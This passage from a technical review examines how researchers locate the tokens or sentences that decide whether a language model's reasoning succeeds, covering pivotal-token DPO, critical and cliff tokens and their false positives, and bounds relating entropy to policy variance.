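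Their own example does not meet this condition. The team sampled 529 continuations from every position in a GPT-4o solution to a competition problem, which the model solved 31 per cent of the time. At one point the most likely token was "product", with a probability of 0.66, but the model sampled "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, and success became likely. Later it sampled a token with a probability of 0.12 instead of one with 0.88, and the chance of success dropped again. Many other tokens in the solution were just as improbable but did not change the chance of success nearly as much.

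The example also shows why the team wanted to isolate single tokens. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. If the whole GPT-4o solution is the preferred response, training also reinforces the risky late token, and strongly, because that token was improbable. Abdin and colleagues instead end the prompt immediately before a pivotal token and make each response one token long. At the first pivotal position in the example, the preferred response could be "negative" and the rejected one "product".

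The rejected token isn't always a mistake. In one of their pairs, the model can clear the fractions from an equation by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are valid, but this model reaches the right answer more often by cross-multiplying. Whether a token is pivotal can therefore depend on the model as well as the problem.

This stage of Phi-4's training used about 250,000 samples, more than half of them from multiple-choice questions. The team kept only questions with a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare when a question is very easy or very hard. A second DPO stage used full-length responses that GPT-4o had judged. The scores with each stage left out were as follows:

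| Test | Before DPO | Pivotal pairs only | Full responses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard (judged by a GPT-4 model) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

On MATH, the whole gain comes from the pivotal pairs. But the two stages differ in their questions, in how the team decided which response was better, and in the length of the responses. Training on pairs checked against a known solution may improve mathematics more than training on pairs ranked by a judge. Attributing the gain to the single-token format would require a comparison with full-length pairs made from the same questions with the same check.

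### The point of no return

*Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies only wrong answers. The researchers sample 64 continuations after every token. They define the critical token as the first one after which all 64 fail and the success rate stays below 5 per cent for the rest of the answer. In their main example, the critical token is "owed" in an answer to a word problem, where "paid" would usually have led to the right answer.

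The team found a token meeting both conditions in all 100 wrong answers they examined from the MATH training set, and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K. The definition almost guarantees this high rate, because the success probability of a wrong answer must reach zero somewhere. The token's location is more informative. People who marked the actual error chose a different token in 65 per cent of the GSM8K answers and 87 per cent of the MATH ones. On GSM8K, the critical token came before the error about as often as after it. On MATH, it came earlier in 56 cases and later in 31, so the model was often already unlikely to reach a correct answer before it wrote anything that a reader would mark as wrong.

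Lin and colleagues then banned the critical token, so the model had to write something else. About 30 per cent of single attempts now succeeded. This is a large value gap, since success after the critical token is zero by definition, but the token may have lowered the chance of success only slightly. If the model was 90 per cent likely to write it, the chance of success just before it was only about 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.03, and most of the original chance had already been lost.

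Ko and colleagues deleted either the critical token or the first token at which the success probability fell sharply, and resampled from there. Resampling from the earlier sharp fall recovered more correct answers in 18 of 19 comparable settings. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K, the average success rate was 43 per cent from the sharp fall and 12 per cent from the critical token.

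For training, Lin and colleagues replaced rollouts with a method called contrastive estimation. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct answers and another on wrong ones, and gave each token $y_t$ of a wrong answer a score $s_t$:

$$\log s_t=(1+\beta)\log P^{+}(y_t)-\beta\log P^{-}(y_t)-\log Z.$$

Here $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the probabilities that the two copies assign to the token given the text before it, $\beta$ is 1 in their experiments, and $Z$ makes the scores over the vocabulary sum to one. A token gets a low score when the "wrong" copy gives it a high probability and the "right" copy does not. Their version of DPO, cDPO, multiplies each token's contribution in the rejected answer by $1-s_t$, so training penalises low-scoring tokens most.

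They estimate that the method uses 0.002 per cent of the compute that rollouts need on GSM8K. However, they count a pass over a complete answer as one unit, the same as a single token of a rollout, and leave out the 64 solutions per problem that they sampled to train the two copies. The method still uses far less compute than running rollouts at every token.

Averaged over three models, cDPO scored 77.2 per cent on GSM8K and 33.4 per cent on MATH500. Ordinary DPO reached at most 71.3 and 30.5, and the strongest alternative, which adds a term that keeps correct answers probable, reached 75.4 and 32.3. Weighting tokens by this score therefore helps somewhat, adding one or two points over the strongest alternative. But the score compares two probabilities and doesn't measure success, so the gain doesn't show that the weighted tokens decided the answers.

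### Cliffs and false alarms

Ko and colleagues wanted the token that triggers a failure, and they wanted to separate real drops from noise. They call a token a cliff token if the estimated success probability falls from $\hat p_{t-1}$ before it to $\hat p_t$ after it by more than

$$0.1+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{N}+\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{N}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 is the usual multiplier for a one-sided test at the 95 per cent level. With $N=64$ rollouts, the threshold for a drop is at least 0.18, and it is about 0.24 when the probabilities are near one half.

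In one example, Llama-3.1-8B has to factorise 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It writes a "7" where the 3 should be. Most continuations from just before this token still reach the correct answer, but most from just after it do not. The model ends up answering 22 instead of 25.

The team had seven models of up to 8 billion parameters each answer 230 problems once, drawn from GSM1K, MATH500 and AIME 2025. Rollouts at every position of these 1,610 answers took about 4,000 hours on A100 processors. The team found 709 cliff tokens, in 358 of the answers. Raising the fixed part of the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the count to 202, and raising it to 0.4 cuts it to 80.

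Large single-token drops are therefore rare in this sample, but many of the answers were unlikely or unable to have one. When a model is certain to solve a problem, its success probability seldom falls, and a probability below 0.18 cannot fall far enough to qualify. Llama-3.2-1B's success probability, for example, never reached 0.05 in any of its AIME answers. The definition also leaves out sudden rises, such as the one at "negative".

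To check that the cliffs were real, the researchers sampled new continuations from just before and after the first cliff in each wrong answer. The table gives the average success rate, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Model | GSM1K, before cliff | GSM1K, after cliff | MATH500, before cliff | MATH500, after cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 (21) | 0.23 | 0.54 (27) | 0.27 |
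| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.59 (20) | 0.32 | 0.47 (21) | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.52 (31) | 0.20 | 0.43 (22) | 0.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 (8) | 0.49 | 0.48 (14) | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.63 (20) | 0.38 | 0.44 (21) | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.38 (4) | 0.36 | 0.58 (9) | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 (4) | 0.28 | 0.45 (9) | 0.34 |

The effect is large and clear for the Llama models but much weaker for the Qwen3 models. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the drop was 0.37 (95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.50). The sample included only cliffs with an initial measured drop of more than 0.18. On fresh rollouts, however, the average drop was 0.02 for Qwen3-4B on GSM1K and below 0.18 for both larger Qwen3 models on both tests. In MATH500 answers that ended correctly, the drop was 0.05 for Qwen3-8B and 0.01 for Qwen3-4B.

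The shrinkage is a selection effect, because a test that examines hundreds of noisy differences per answer and keeps the largest will keep some that are mostly luck. Even if the true success probability stays at 0.5, the threshold flags about three positions in every thousand, which is more than one false cliff in a 500-token answer. In addition, 48 per cent of Qwen3-8B's cliffs are tokens to which the model gave a probability above 99 per cent. The true drop at such a token can't exceed 0.01, because continuations from before the token nearly always include it. The count of 709 is therefore too high, and the error is probably worst for the Qwen models.

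Of the 358 answers with at least one cliff, 116 (32 per cent) still ended correctly. Ko and colleagues attribute this to self-correction, which is visible in one case. Qwen3-4B's chance of solving an AIME problem fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then rose to 0.80 after it wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B, however, 17 of 33 answers with cliffs ended correctly, and some of these probably had no real cliff to recover from. Even a real cliff leaves some chance of success. After the Llama-3.1-8B cliffs on GSM1K, almost a quarter of continuations still reached the right answer.

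### What more samples reveal

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) took far more samples to test how much of the apparent movement in the outcome distribution is noise. For two multiple-choice questions, they drew 1,000 continuations for each plausible token at every position. The distribution had been jagged with 20 samples, but with 1,000 it was smooth almost everywhere and changed sharply at only a few points. They then collected 200 samples per token for 100 questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 200 per sentence with a reasoning model of the same size, generating 1.77 billion tokens in all.

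They report that the disagreement between independent batches shrinks almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as pure sampling noise should. This would happen however jagged the underlying curve was, because all the batches at a position come from the same distribution. The curve also flattens when the noise is gone, which is better evidence that there are few forks.

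If neighbouring positions have nearly the same outcome distribution, their samples can be pooled. The estimator in *Forking Fast* first looks for breaks in the curve, then averages nearby samples between breaks, giving closer positions more weight. With 30 samples at every fourth token, the result is as accurate as raw data with 3.3 times as many samples. The factor is 5 with 5 samples, and there is no advantage with 100.

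Smoothing was slightly less accurate than the raw data at the forks that matter most here, those that move at least 20 per cent of the probability from some answers to others. Looking only at every sixteenth token saves more computation but largely misses the forks. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues limited Llama's continuations to 400 tokens and the reasoning model's to 1,536, so the smooth curves come from texts much shorter than those in the reinforcement-learning experiments.

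Success probability seems to change less steadily in longer reasoning. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured success probability, which they call potential, along correct answers to AIME 2024 problems. They used 128 rollouts per position and six models, from Qwen3-0.6B to Llama-3.1-70B, and left out problems that a model always solved. They prove that success probability rises on average along correct answers, but it rose more or less steadily in only 15 to 45 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, and fell sharply at some point in 5 to 41 per cent. Most of these answers therefore don't meet the condition under which pivotal token search finds every pivotal token.

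Sharp rises, which Bachmann and colleagues call insights, occurred in 36 to 62 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. The team concludes that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps, but their figures support this for only some answers. When a correct answer starts with a low success probability, that probability has to rise at some point, but for four of the six models fewer than half of the answers had a sharp rise. In the remaining answers, the probability rose more gradually or too unevenly to fit the definition.

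The steps that raise the chance of a correct answer are sometimes those a mathematician would pick. In a geometry problem, Qwen2.5-7B's chances rose when it identified a symmetry and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. They fell when it tried an inequality that was true but too weak to solve the problem. But the last rise came from ordinary arithmetic, no harder to a human reader than the calculations just before it. In another answer, Qwen3-0.6B's chances were still near zero after a long passage, and the token that changed the outcome was the answer itself, a correct guess of 80.

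### Tokens or sentences

Bachmann and colleagues describe whole steps, such as noticing a symmetry, and a step can take many tokens, so the token may not be the right unit. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and Macar argue that the sentence is a better one, because a reasoning text runs to thousands of tokens and its sentences are the natural intermediate states of the computation.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) cuts off a model's text just before a sentence, has the model write other sentences in its place, and keeps those with a different meaning. Rollouts then show how the distribution of final answers changes. The sentences with the largest effects, called thought anchors, mostly set out a plan or deal with uncertainty. Certain attention heads, the parts of the model that draw information from earlier text, consistently focus on these sentences as the model writes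 later ones.

*Thought Branches* (2025) gives the measure as a formula:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers with sentence $S_i$ in place, and $p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)$ is the distribution when a sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning replaces it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. If the model answers 180 nine times in ten with $S_i$ and five times in ten with the replacement, and its only other answer is the same wrong number in both cases, the importance is about 0.51 nats.

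The filter on meaning removes a weakness of token-level tests. If the model can write "suppose" or "assume" and then make the same assumption, swapping the words doesn't change the chance of a correct answer, even when the assumption decides the answer. Because advantages add, small changes can also build up. Five tokens that each lower the success probability by 0.08 lower it by 0.40 together, even though none of them is a cliff or a pivotal token at a threshold of 0.2.

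To see whether they could save rollouts, Ko and colleagues divided their answers into blocks of 4 to 32 tokens and applied the cliff test to the two ends of each block. About 40 per cent of the blocks with a significant fall contained no cliff token, as would happen if small drops accumulated. The block test also missed around 60 per cent of the known cliffs, even with four-token blocks. They take this as a reason to test every token, since a drop can reverse within a block. But after a real drop, the success probability stays at its new level on average, because the rollouts after a token are samples of what happens next. A dip that disappears within four tokens is therefore more likely to be noise in the estimate, which is another sign that the list of cliffs includes false alarms.

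Sentences are too coarse a unit for some purposes. The "7" in Llama's factorisation and the "Mia" in GPT-3.5's answer each appear in an otherwise ordinary sentence, and replacing the whole sentence would show that it mattered but not which token was responsible. It would also hide the finding that a bracket can change the answer. A method that trains on single tokens, as phi-4's did, needs to identify the token. A sentence is a better unit for counting the choices in an argument, because it is closer to a complete idea and the count doesn't depend on how many tokens the model used to express it.

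Either way, the measurement takes a lot of compute. *Forking Fast* reports similar compute savings for sentences and tokens. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* uses small classifiers to predict a sentence's importance from the model's internal activations, which requires no rollouts once the classifiers are trained.

Measuring a sentence's importance by removing it has its own problem, which *Thought Branches* calls resilience. When the researchers remove a sentence and let the model continue, the same idea often returns later in the text. The sentence then appears unimportant, although the answer may depend on the idea. *Thought Branches* therefore adds a second measure, which compares outcomes only when the idea is absent from the entire continuation. If an idea keeps returning after its removal, the question and the earlier text had already made it likely, so the model did not choose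 it at the sentence where it first appeared.

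## Uncertainty about the next token versus effect on the outcome

Measuring one token's effect on the outcome takes at least two batches of rollouts, while measuring its entropy takes very little computation beyond generating the text. Li (2025) shows in *The Variance of Thought* that entropy can partly replace the rollouts. When a model is almost certain of its next token, the choice at that position accounts for almost none of the variation in the model's success. When the model is uncertain, the choice may matter a great deal or not at all.

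### Policy variance and dispersion

Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the model writes token $a$ at some position, and $Q(a)$ the success probability once it has. Before the token, the success probability is the weighted average $V=\sum_a p(a)Q(a)$, so the token's advantage is $A(a)=Q(a)-V$. Li defines the policy variance of the position as the variance of $Q$ over the tokens the model might sample. This is the same as the average squared advantage:

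$$\sigma^2=\sum_a p(a)\,\big(Q(a)-V\big)^2=\sum_a p(a)\,A(a)^2.$$

In the multiplication example, "30" has a probability of 0.9 and an advantage of +0.09, and "35" has a probability of 0.1 and an advantage of −0.81. The policy variance is 0.9 × 0.09² + 0.1 × 0.81², or about 0.073. Li calls a position a critical fork if its policy variance reaches a chosen threshold.

Estimating $Q$ takes rollouts after every plausible token. Dispersion needs only the probabilities:

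$$D=1-\sum_a p(a)^2.$$

This is the chance that two tokens sampled independently at the same position would differ. It is zero when one token has probability 1, 0.18 for a 90/10 split, 0.5 for an even split between two tokens and 0.75 for an even split among four. Like entropy, it does not depend on the reward.

### The limit on a likely token's advantage

Suppose a token has probability $p$ and leads to success with probability $Q$, and let $\bar Q$ be the average success probability after all the other tokens, weighted by how likely they are. Then $V=pQ+(1-p)\bar Q$, and subtracting this from $Q$ gives

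$$A=(1-p)\,(Q-\bar Q).$$

Both $Q$ and $\bar Q$ lie between 0 and 1, so the size of their difference can't exceed 1, and the size of the advantage can't exceed $1-p$. The limit already applied to near-certain cliff tokens is a special case of this bound. For example, a token with a probability of 0.99 can raise or lower the chance of success by at most 0.01.

From this limit, Li derives the result that policy variance can't exceed dispersion. A different argument gives a bound twice as tight. Sample two tokens independently at the same position. The variance of $Q$ is half the average squared difference between their two values of $Q$. That difference is zero if the tokens are the same and at most 1 if they differ, so

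$$\sigma^2\le\tfrac12 D.$$

If two tokens have probabilities $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ and their values differ by $\Delta$, the policy variance is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ and half the dispersion is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The two are equal when one token guarantees success and the other guarantees failure.

The bound rules out high policy variance at many positions without any rollouts. In the census by Wang and colleagues, about half the positions had entropy below 0.01 nats, which means that the most likely token had a probability of at least 99.8 per cent. Policy variance at each of those positions is therefore at most about 0.002.

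The bound is less useful in the middle of the range. A policy variance of 0.16 requires a dispersion of at least 0.32, which an 80/20 split provides. That split has an entropy of 0.50 nats, below the census's cutoff of 0.672 for the top fifth. The choice of token at a position can therefore strongly affect the outcome even if the position is not among the most uncertain fifth.

The current success probability, $V$, also limits policy variance, which can't exceed $V(1-V)$. If the model has a 2 per cent chance of solving the problem from some point, the policy variance there is at most 0.02, even if the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Li also shows that the chance of sampling a token that raises the success probability by $c$ or more is at most $V/c$. With $V$ at 2 per cent, the model has at most a one-in-ten chance of sampling a token that adds 0.2 or more. The same entropy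 can therefore accompany a large effect on the outcome of a problem of medium difficulty and almost no effect on one that the model nearly always fails.

### Four positions with two options

The following invented positions each offer two tokens. In the uneven splits, the rare token is the better one if there is any difference.

| Probabilities | Value gap | Entropy (nats) | Dispersion | Policy variance | Advantage of the two tokens |
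|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.16 | −0.40 and +0.40 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.02 | 0.008 | −0.009 and +0.891 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The even split with no gap is like the choice between "so" and "thus". It would rank in the top fifth by entropy, but both options lead to the same chance of success. The even split with a gap of 0.8 has the same entropy and dispersion, but the model is equally likely to take a method that usually works or one that usually fails. No function of the probabilities alone can distinguish these two positions.

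The uneven split with a gap of 0.9 is harder to classify. Suppose the common token leads to success 5 per cent of the time and the rare one 95 per cent of the time. The probability of success before the choice is 0.059. When the model writes the common token, as it nearly always does, that probability falls by 0.009, which is too small a change to detect with 64 rollouts on each side. Forcing the rare token raises it by 0.891.

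Policy variance measures how much a position affects the outcome when the model samples its own tokens. It is very low here, because this position explains almost none of the difference between sampled answers. The value gap measures how much the choice of token could affect the outcome if something other than the model's current policy made that choice, and this position has the largest value gap in the table.

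Li calls these situations uncertainty forks and exploration forks. At an uncertainty fork the split is roughly even, so a few samples include both options and the difficulty is deciding between them. At an exploration fork the better token is rare, so the model needs many samples to produce it even once. According to Li, the difficulty there is retaining the rare update in its favour while the model still confidently prefers the other token. Li proves that finding a token with an advantage of at least $c$ takes on average at least $1+c^2/\sigma^2$ samples. For the rare token in the table, this bound is 100 samples, which is exactly the average implied by its probability of 0.01. Eight answers that all passed through this position would have an 8 per cent chance of including the rare token at least once.

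Identifying the kind of fork at a two-token position requires both entropy and policy variance. For example, an entropy of 0.056 nats means the probabilities are split 99/1, and with that split, a policy variance of 0.008 means the two tokens' values differ by 0.9.

Li proposes a search for critical forks that first skips every position with low dispersion, then runs rollouts at the others, starting from both likely and unlikely tokens to catch both kinds of fork. But the first step can skip the exploration forks that the later rollouts are meant to find. With a threshold of 0.01, the search would skip a 99.9/0.1 split, whose dispersion is 0.002, even if the rare token turned certain failure into certain success. This is consistent with Li's definition of a critical fork, which depends only on the model's own sampling.

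Positions like this may be common. In *Beyond the Fork*, Cui (2025) looked for tokens where a small model was confident but a stronger one disagreed. Cui had Qwen2.5-3B answer the hardest problems in MATH500 and compared its next-token probabilities with those of Qwen3-8B at more than 300,000 positions. At many positions, the small model had near-zero entropy but the stronger model strongly disagreed. These "silent errors" were more frequent in wrong answers than in right ones. Some were opening words such as "To" and "First", which Cui interprets as the model committing too early to a line of reasoning.

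However, the stronger model's disagreement does not measure a value gap. Some of the highest-scoring tokens were pieces of mathematical notation that the two models may just format differently. Wrong answers also come disproportionately from harder problems, on which the models may disagree more for other reasons. Forcing the stronger model's token at these positions and running rollouts would show how often that token makes a correct answer more likely.

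### Cliffs at near-certain tokens

The limit on a likely token's advantage can also be used to test published results. Ko and colleagues sort their cliff tokens, the tokens at which the measured success probability drops sharply, by how sure the model was. Their threshold is an entropy of 0.056 nats, the lowest possible when the most likely token has a probability of 0.99. A cliff is "deterministic" if the entropy was below this threshold and the model wrote its most likely token, which therefore had a probability above 0.99. Above the threshold, a cliff is "uncertain" if the model wrote its most likely token and "sampled-off" if it wrote a less likely one.

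Of Qwen3-8B's 96 cliffs, 46 are deterministic. The true drop at each of these is at most 0.01, but the test flags only drops of at least 0.18, so nearly all of each measured drop must be noise.

This argument requires the rollouts to use the same sampling settings as the entropy figures, since a token could be nearly certain under one group of settings and not under another. Ko and colleagues used the same settings for the original answers and the rollouts, and these settings make the limit on the drop even stricter. With the Qwen models, the sampler kept only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reached 0.80. A token with a probability of 0.99 reaches that threshold alone, so every rollout that starts just before the token begins with it. The rollouts from before and after the token are then two samples from the same distribution, and the true drop is zero. The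 same applies to the Llama models, where the threshold was 0.90, and to Gemma, where it was 0.95.

Ko and colleagues found six cliffs in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B where the model wrote a less likely token at a position below the dividing line, although the sampler should have excluded those tokens. The recorded probabilities may therefore have differed from those used in sampling at a few positions, but that would hardly explain the 207 deterministic cliffs across the seven models.

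Chance can explain these cliffs. At a true success probability of 0.5, the random difference between two batches of 64 rollouts has a standard deviation of about 5.7 successes. The test requires a drop of 16, so its false-positive rate is about three per thousand. At a true success probability of 0.9, the rate is only a few per ten thousand. Ko and colleagues don't estimate how many cliffs would appear by chance.

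The deterministic cliffs give a rough estimate of how many cliffs are false overall. If noise is equally likely to flag any token, near-certain tokens' share of the false cliffs should match their share of the text. Near-certain tokens make up 69.1 per cent of Qwen3-8B's text, and all 46 cliffs on them are false, so about 67 of its 96 cliffs would be false (46 ÷ 0.691). The last column of the table gives this estimate for every model.

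| Model | Cliffs | Deterministic, % of cliffs | Deterministic, % of all tokens | Sampled-off, % of cliffs | Sampled-off, % of all tokens | Estimated false cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 47.9 | 69.1 | 17.7 | 3.1 | 67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 44.4 | 73.9 | 19.4 | 2.5 | 43 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 124 | 29.8 | 64.3 | 28.2 | 3.5 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 127 | 22.0 | 66.8 | 52.8 | 4.8 | 42 |
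| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 16.8 | 73.5 | 54.7 | 4.0 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 111 | 9.0 | 74.3 | 62.2 | 3.6 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84 | 45.2 | 77.6 | 21.4 | 2.7 | 49 |

By this estimate, about 290 of the 709 cliffs (roughly 40 per cent) are false. The true number could be higher or lower, because noise is greatest where the success probability is near one half, and near-certain tokens may be more or less common there than elsewhere.

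The false-positive rate is high enough to produce these numbers. At three per thousand, about 22,000 tokens at even odds would produce 67 false cliffs. That is an average of fewer than 100 such tokens per answer across Qwen3-8B's 230 answers.

Ko and colleagues' new rollouts at the first cliff in each answer also fit the estimate. The drop, averaged over right and wrong answers, was about 0.08 for Qwen3-8B and 0.26 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the false cliffs had an average drop of zero, the remaining cliffs would average about 0.26 for Qwen3-8B and 0.39 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both averages are above the 0.18 minimum, as expected for real cliffs.

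This affects how to interpret the taxonomy. Ko and colleagues observe that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families have a higher share of deterministic cliffs, and they suggest that errors shift from unlucky sampling to confident mistakes as models grow. But the share would also rise if a larger model had fewer real cliffs and a similar number of false ones. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-8B, the number of deterministic cliffs rose from 37 to 46, while sampled-off cliffs fell from 35 to 17.

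They also found that Qwen3-0.6B's first choice matched Qwen3-8B's at 44 of Qwen3-8B's 46 deterministic cliffs, which they take as a sign of a bias shared across the family. Two models would probably also agree on most near-certain tokens that aren't cliffs, since grammar or arithmetic usually determines them.

A training experiment by Ko and colleagues does not clearly confirm the difference between the types. They trained models to prefer an alternative token over the cliff token. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K was 82.2 per cent before training, 82.1 after training on deterministic cliffs, 84.6 after uncertain ones and 83.1 after sampled-off ones. They suggest that deterministic cliffs brought no improvement because a probability of 99.9 per cent is hard to shift, but false cliffs would give the same result. The amount of data also affected the scores. With equal numbers of training tokens,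 they were 82.1, 83.0 and 83.0 in the same order, and for Llama-3.2-1B the deterministic cliffs gave the best result on two of the three main tests.

Cliffs are more likely to be real when the model sampled a token other than its first choice. These sampled-off tokens account for 53 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's cliffs but only 5 per cent of its tokens. When Ko and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B's 17 sampled-off tokens with the model's first choice, the success probability rose in 15 cases. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because the researchers had chosen those tokens for their low measured success.

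An appendix repeats the classification with a higher entropy threshold of 0.325 nats. About 22 per cent of tokens exceed it in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and those tokens include 44 per cent of Qwen3-8B's cliffs and 72 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's. After subtracting the estimated false cliffs, over 90 per cent of the remaining cliffs are above the threshold in both models. So the most uncertain fifth or so of tokens probably includes nearly all the large drops that occur when these models write.

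Cliffs are nearly always high-entropy tokens, but a high-entropy token is very unlikely to be a cliff. If Qwen3-8B's 230 answers averaged only 300 tokens, they would contain about 15,000 high-entropy tokens, and only 42 of those were flagged as cliffs. These figures cover only drops at the token the model actually wrote. They leave out sudden rises, as well as rare tokens that would have helped if the model had chosen them.

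### Banning and corrupting tokens

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, compared tokens' entropy with their importance by banning individual tokens, and found no relationship. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes text and learns to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities. They selected 200 of the tokens on which the student, Qwen3-4B, still disagreed with its teacher after training, and banned each one in turn so that the student could never write it. They call a token a pillar if banning it lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point and the drop was statistically significant.

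Seven tokens qualified on MATH-500 and three on IFEval, which tests instruction following. No token qualified on both. Across the 200 tokens, the correlation between the effect of the ban and the trained student's entropy was 0.06 on MATH-500 and −0.04 on IFEval. Jiang and colleagues conclude that pillar tokens are not forking tokens.

The correlation was unlikely to be large, because most of the measured effects may be noise, which would not correlate with entropy even if the real effects did. With 200 tests at the 5 per cent level, about ten tokens should pass by chance on each benchmark, and Jiang and colleagues report that no single pillar survives a correction for multiple tests. The mathematics list includes "arms" and "tech", which have no obvious role in solving equations.

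The best evidence that some pillars are real is that all ten significant bans lowered accuracy, when by chance alone about half should have raised it. Jiang and colleagues put the probability of such a one-sided result at about 0.002. Their calculation assumes independent tests, but they compared every ban with the same baseline score. If the baseline run happened to score slightly too high, all the bans would look slightly harmful.

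Banning a word also differs from changing one token because the ban applies everywhere in the answer, so it can't show which appearance of the word mattered. The model can often use another word instead. A word's average entropy combines places where the model was certain of the word with places where it was not. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether entropy predicts importance at a given position.

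Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ERPO*, reached the opposite conclusion by corrupting finished answers. In one description of the test, they took 50 questions that Qwen2.5-3B could reliably answer and randomly altered either the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy or the 5 per cent with the lowest. Altering the high-entropy tokens significantly reduced accuracy, while altering the low-entropy ones had little effect. They call the high-entropy positions critical decision pivots and give them more weight in training.

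It is unclear which experiment produced the 35.2 per cent fall reported in their text, because the text cites another paper beside that number. The text describes truncation and random replacement on 2,460 samples from the MATH dataset, but the figure caption describes 50 questions from AMC23, an American mathematics competition.

Even if the effect is as large as reported, it measures sensitivity to damage rather than the effect of choosing between the model's own options. Suppose a model is evenly split between "so" and "thus", and either word leads to the same answer. Replacing that word with a random one could still disrupt the sentence that follows. The experiment forces tokens that the model might never have written, so it measures neither policy variance nor the value gap between realistic alternatives.

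The small effect at low-entropy tokens may also have an explanation that doesn't involve decisions. The lowest 5 per cent are probably mostly word endings and fixed notation, where a reader or a model can easily see what the text should have said. A wrong digit in a calculation is harder to repair. This would reconcile the result with *ReQAT*, in which an error-prone model did more harm when it chose the low-entropy tokens. That experiment covered low-entropy text in general, not only the lowest 5 per cent.

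### A task where the decisive tokens are known

In a simple enough task, a researcher can tell which tokens are decisive without running rollouts. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small, 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers by writing out each step. For 1381 + 1328, the model lists the digits of both numbers, adds the last pair, records the result and the carry, and repeats with the shorter lists. The model first learned from examples with numbers of up to $N$ digits, then trained with reinforcement learning on numbers of $N+1$ or $N+2$ digits.

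Most of the text was copying and single-digit addition, which the model could already do. It made mistakes at the few tokens where it had to write out the extra digit, because it tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. Vassoyan and colleagues report that whenever the model got one of these tokens wrong, its final answer was also wrong.

The model's predictions were also least certain at these positions. Vassoyan and colleagues used a certainty score that is 1 when the entropy is zero and 0 when every token is equally likely. Certainty at the decisive tokens was below the average for the other tokens by 0.33 for a model trained on numbers of up to three digits, 0.21 for one trained on up to five digits, and 0.13 for one trained on up to seven.

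The definition of a "critical" token weakens this as a test, because the token must be decisive and the model must be unusually uncertain about it. A decisive token that the model confidently got wrong would not count. But the structure of the task shows where the extra digit must appear, so the location of the difficulty doesn't depend entirely on the definition.

In this example, uncertainty and importance coincide because the model had learned a habit from shorter numbers that no longer worked, so it gave some probability to the old habit and some to the correct continuation. The task also has very little of what makes entropy misleading in ordinary reasoning, since its fixed format allows no synonyms, alternative connectives or different orderings of the same steps.

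### Wording, content and plans

In ordinary reasoning, a single entropy figure combines several kinds of choice. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates the choice between a connective and new content from the choices of which connective and which content to use. In one constructed example, at a boundary between two thoughts, the chance of a connective is one half and several connectives are possible, but the content that follows is almost settled, with an entropy of 0.08 nats. In another, in the middle of a calculation, the connectives are settled but the content entropy is 1.34 nats, equivalent to nearly four equally likely options.

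Separating content from wording would remove choices like "so" or "thus" from the count, but it would still not measure the effect on the answer. For example, four equally likely options could be four sums that the model has to do anyway and can do in any order.

Researchers disagree about whether entropy still identifies important tokens once the effects of formatting and numbers are removed. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* cites a 2026 finding by Candussio and colleagues that choosing tokens by entropy no longer beat random pruning after this correction. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a review of methods for shortening reasoning texts, finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens are real forks or only places where the model's prediction is uncertain.

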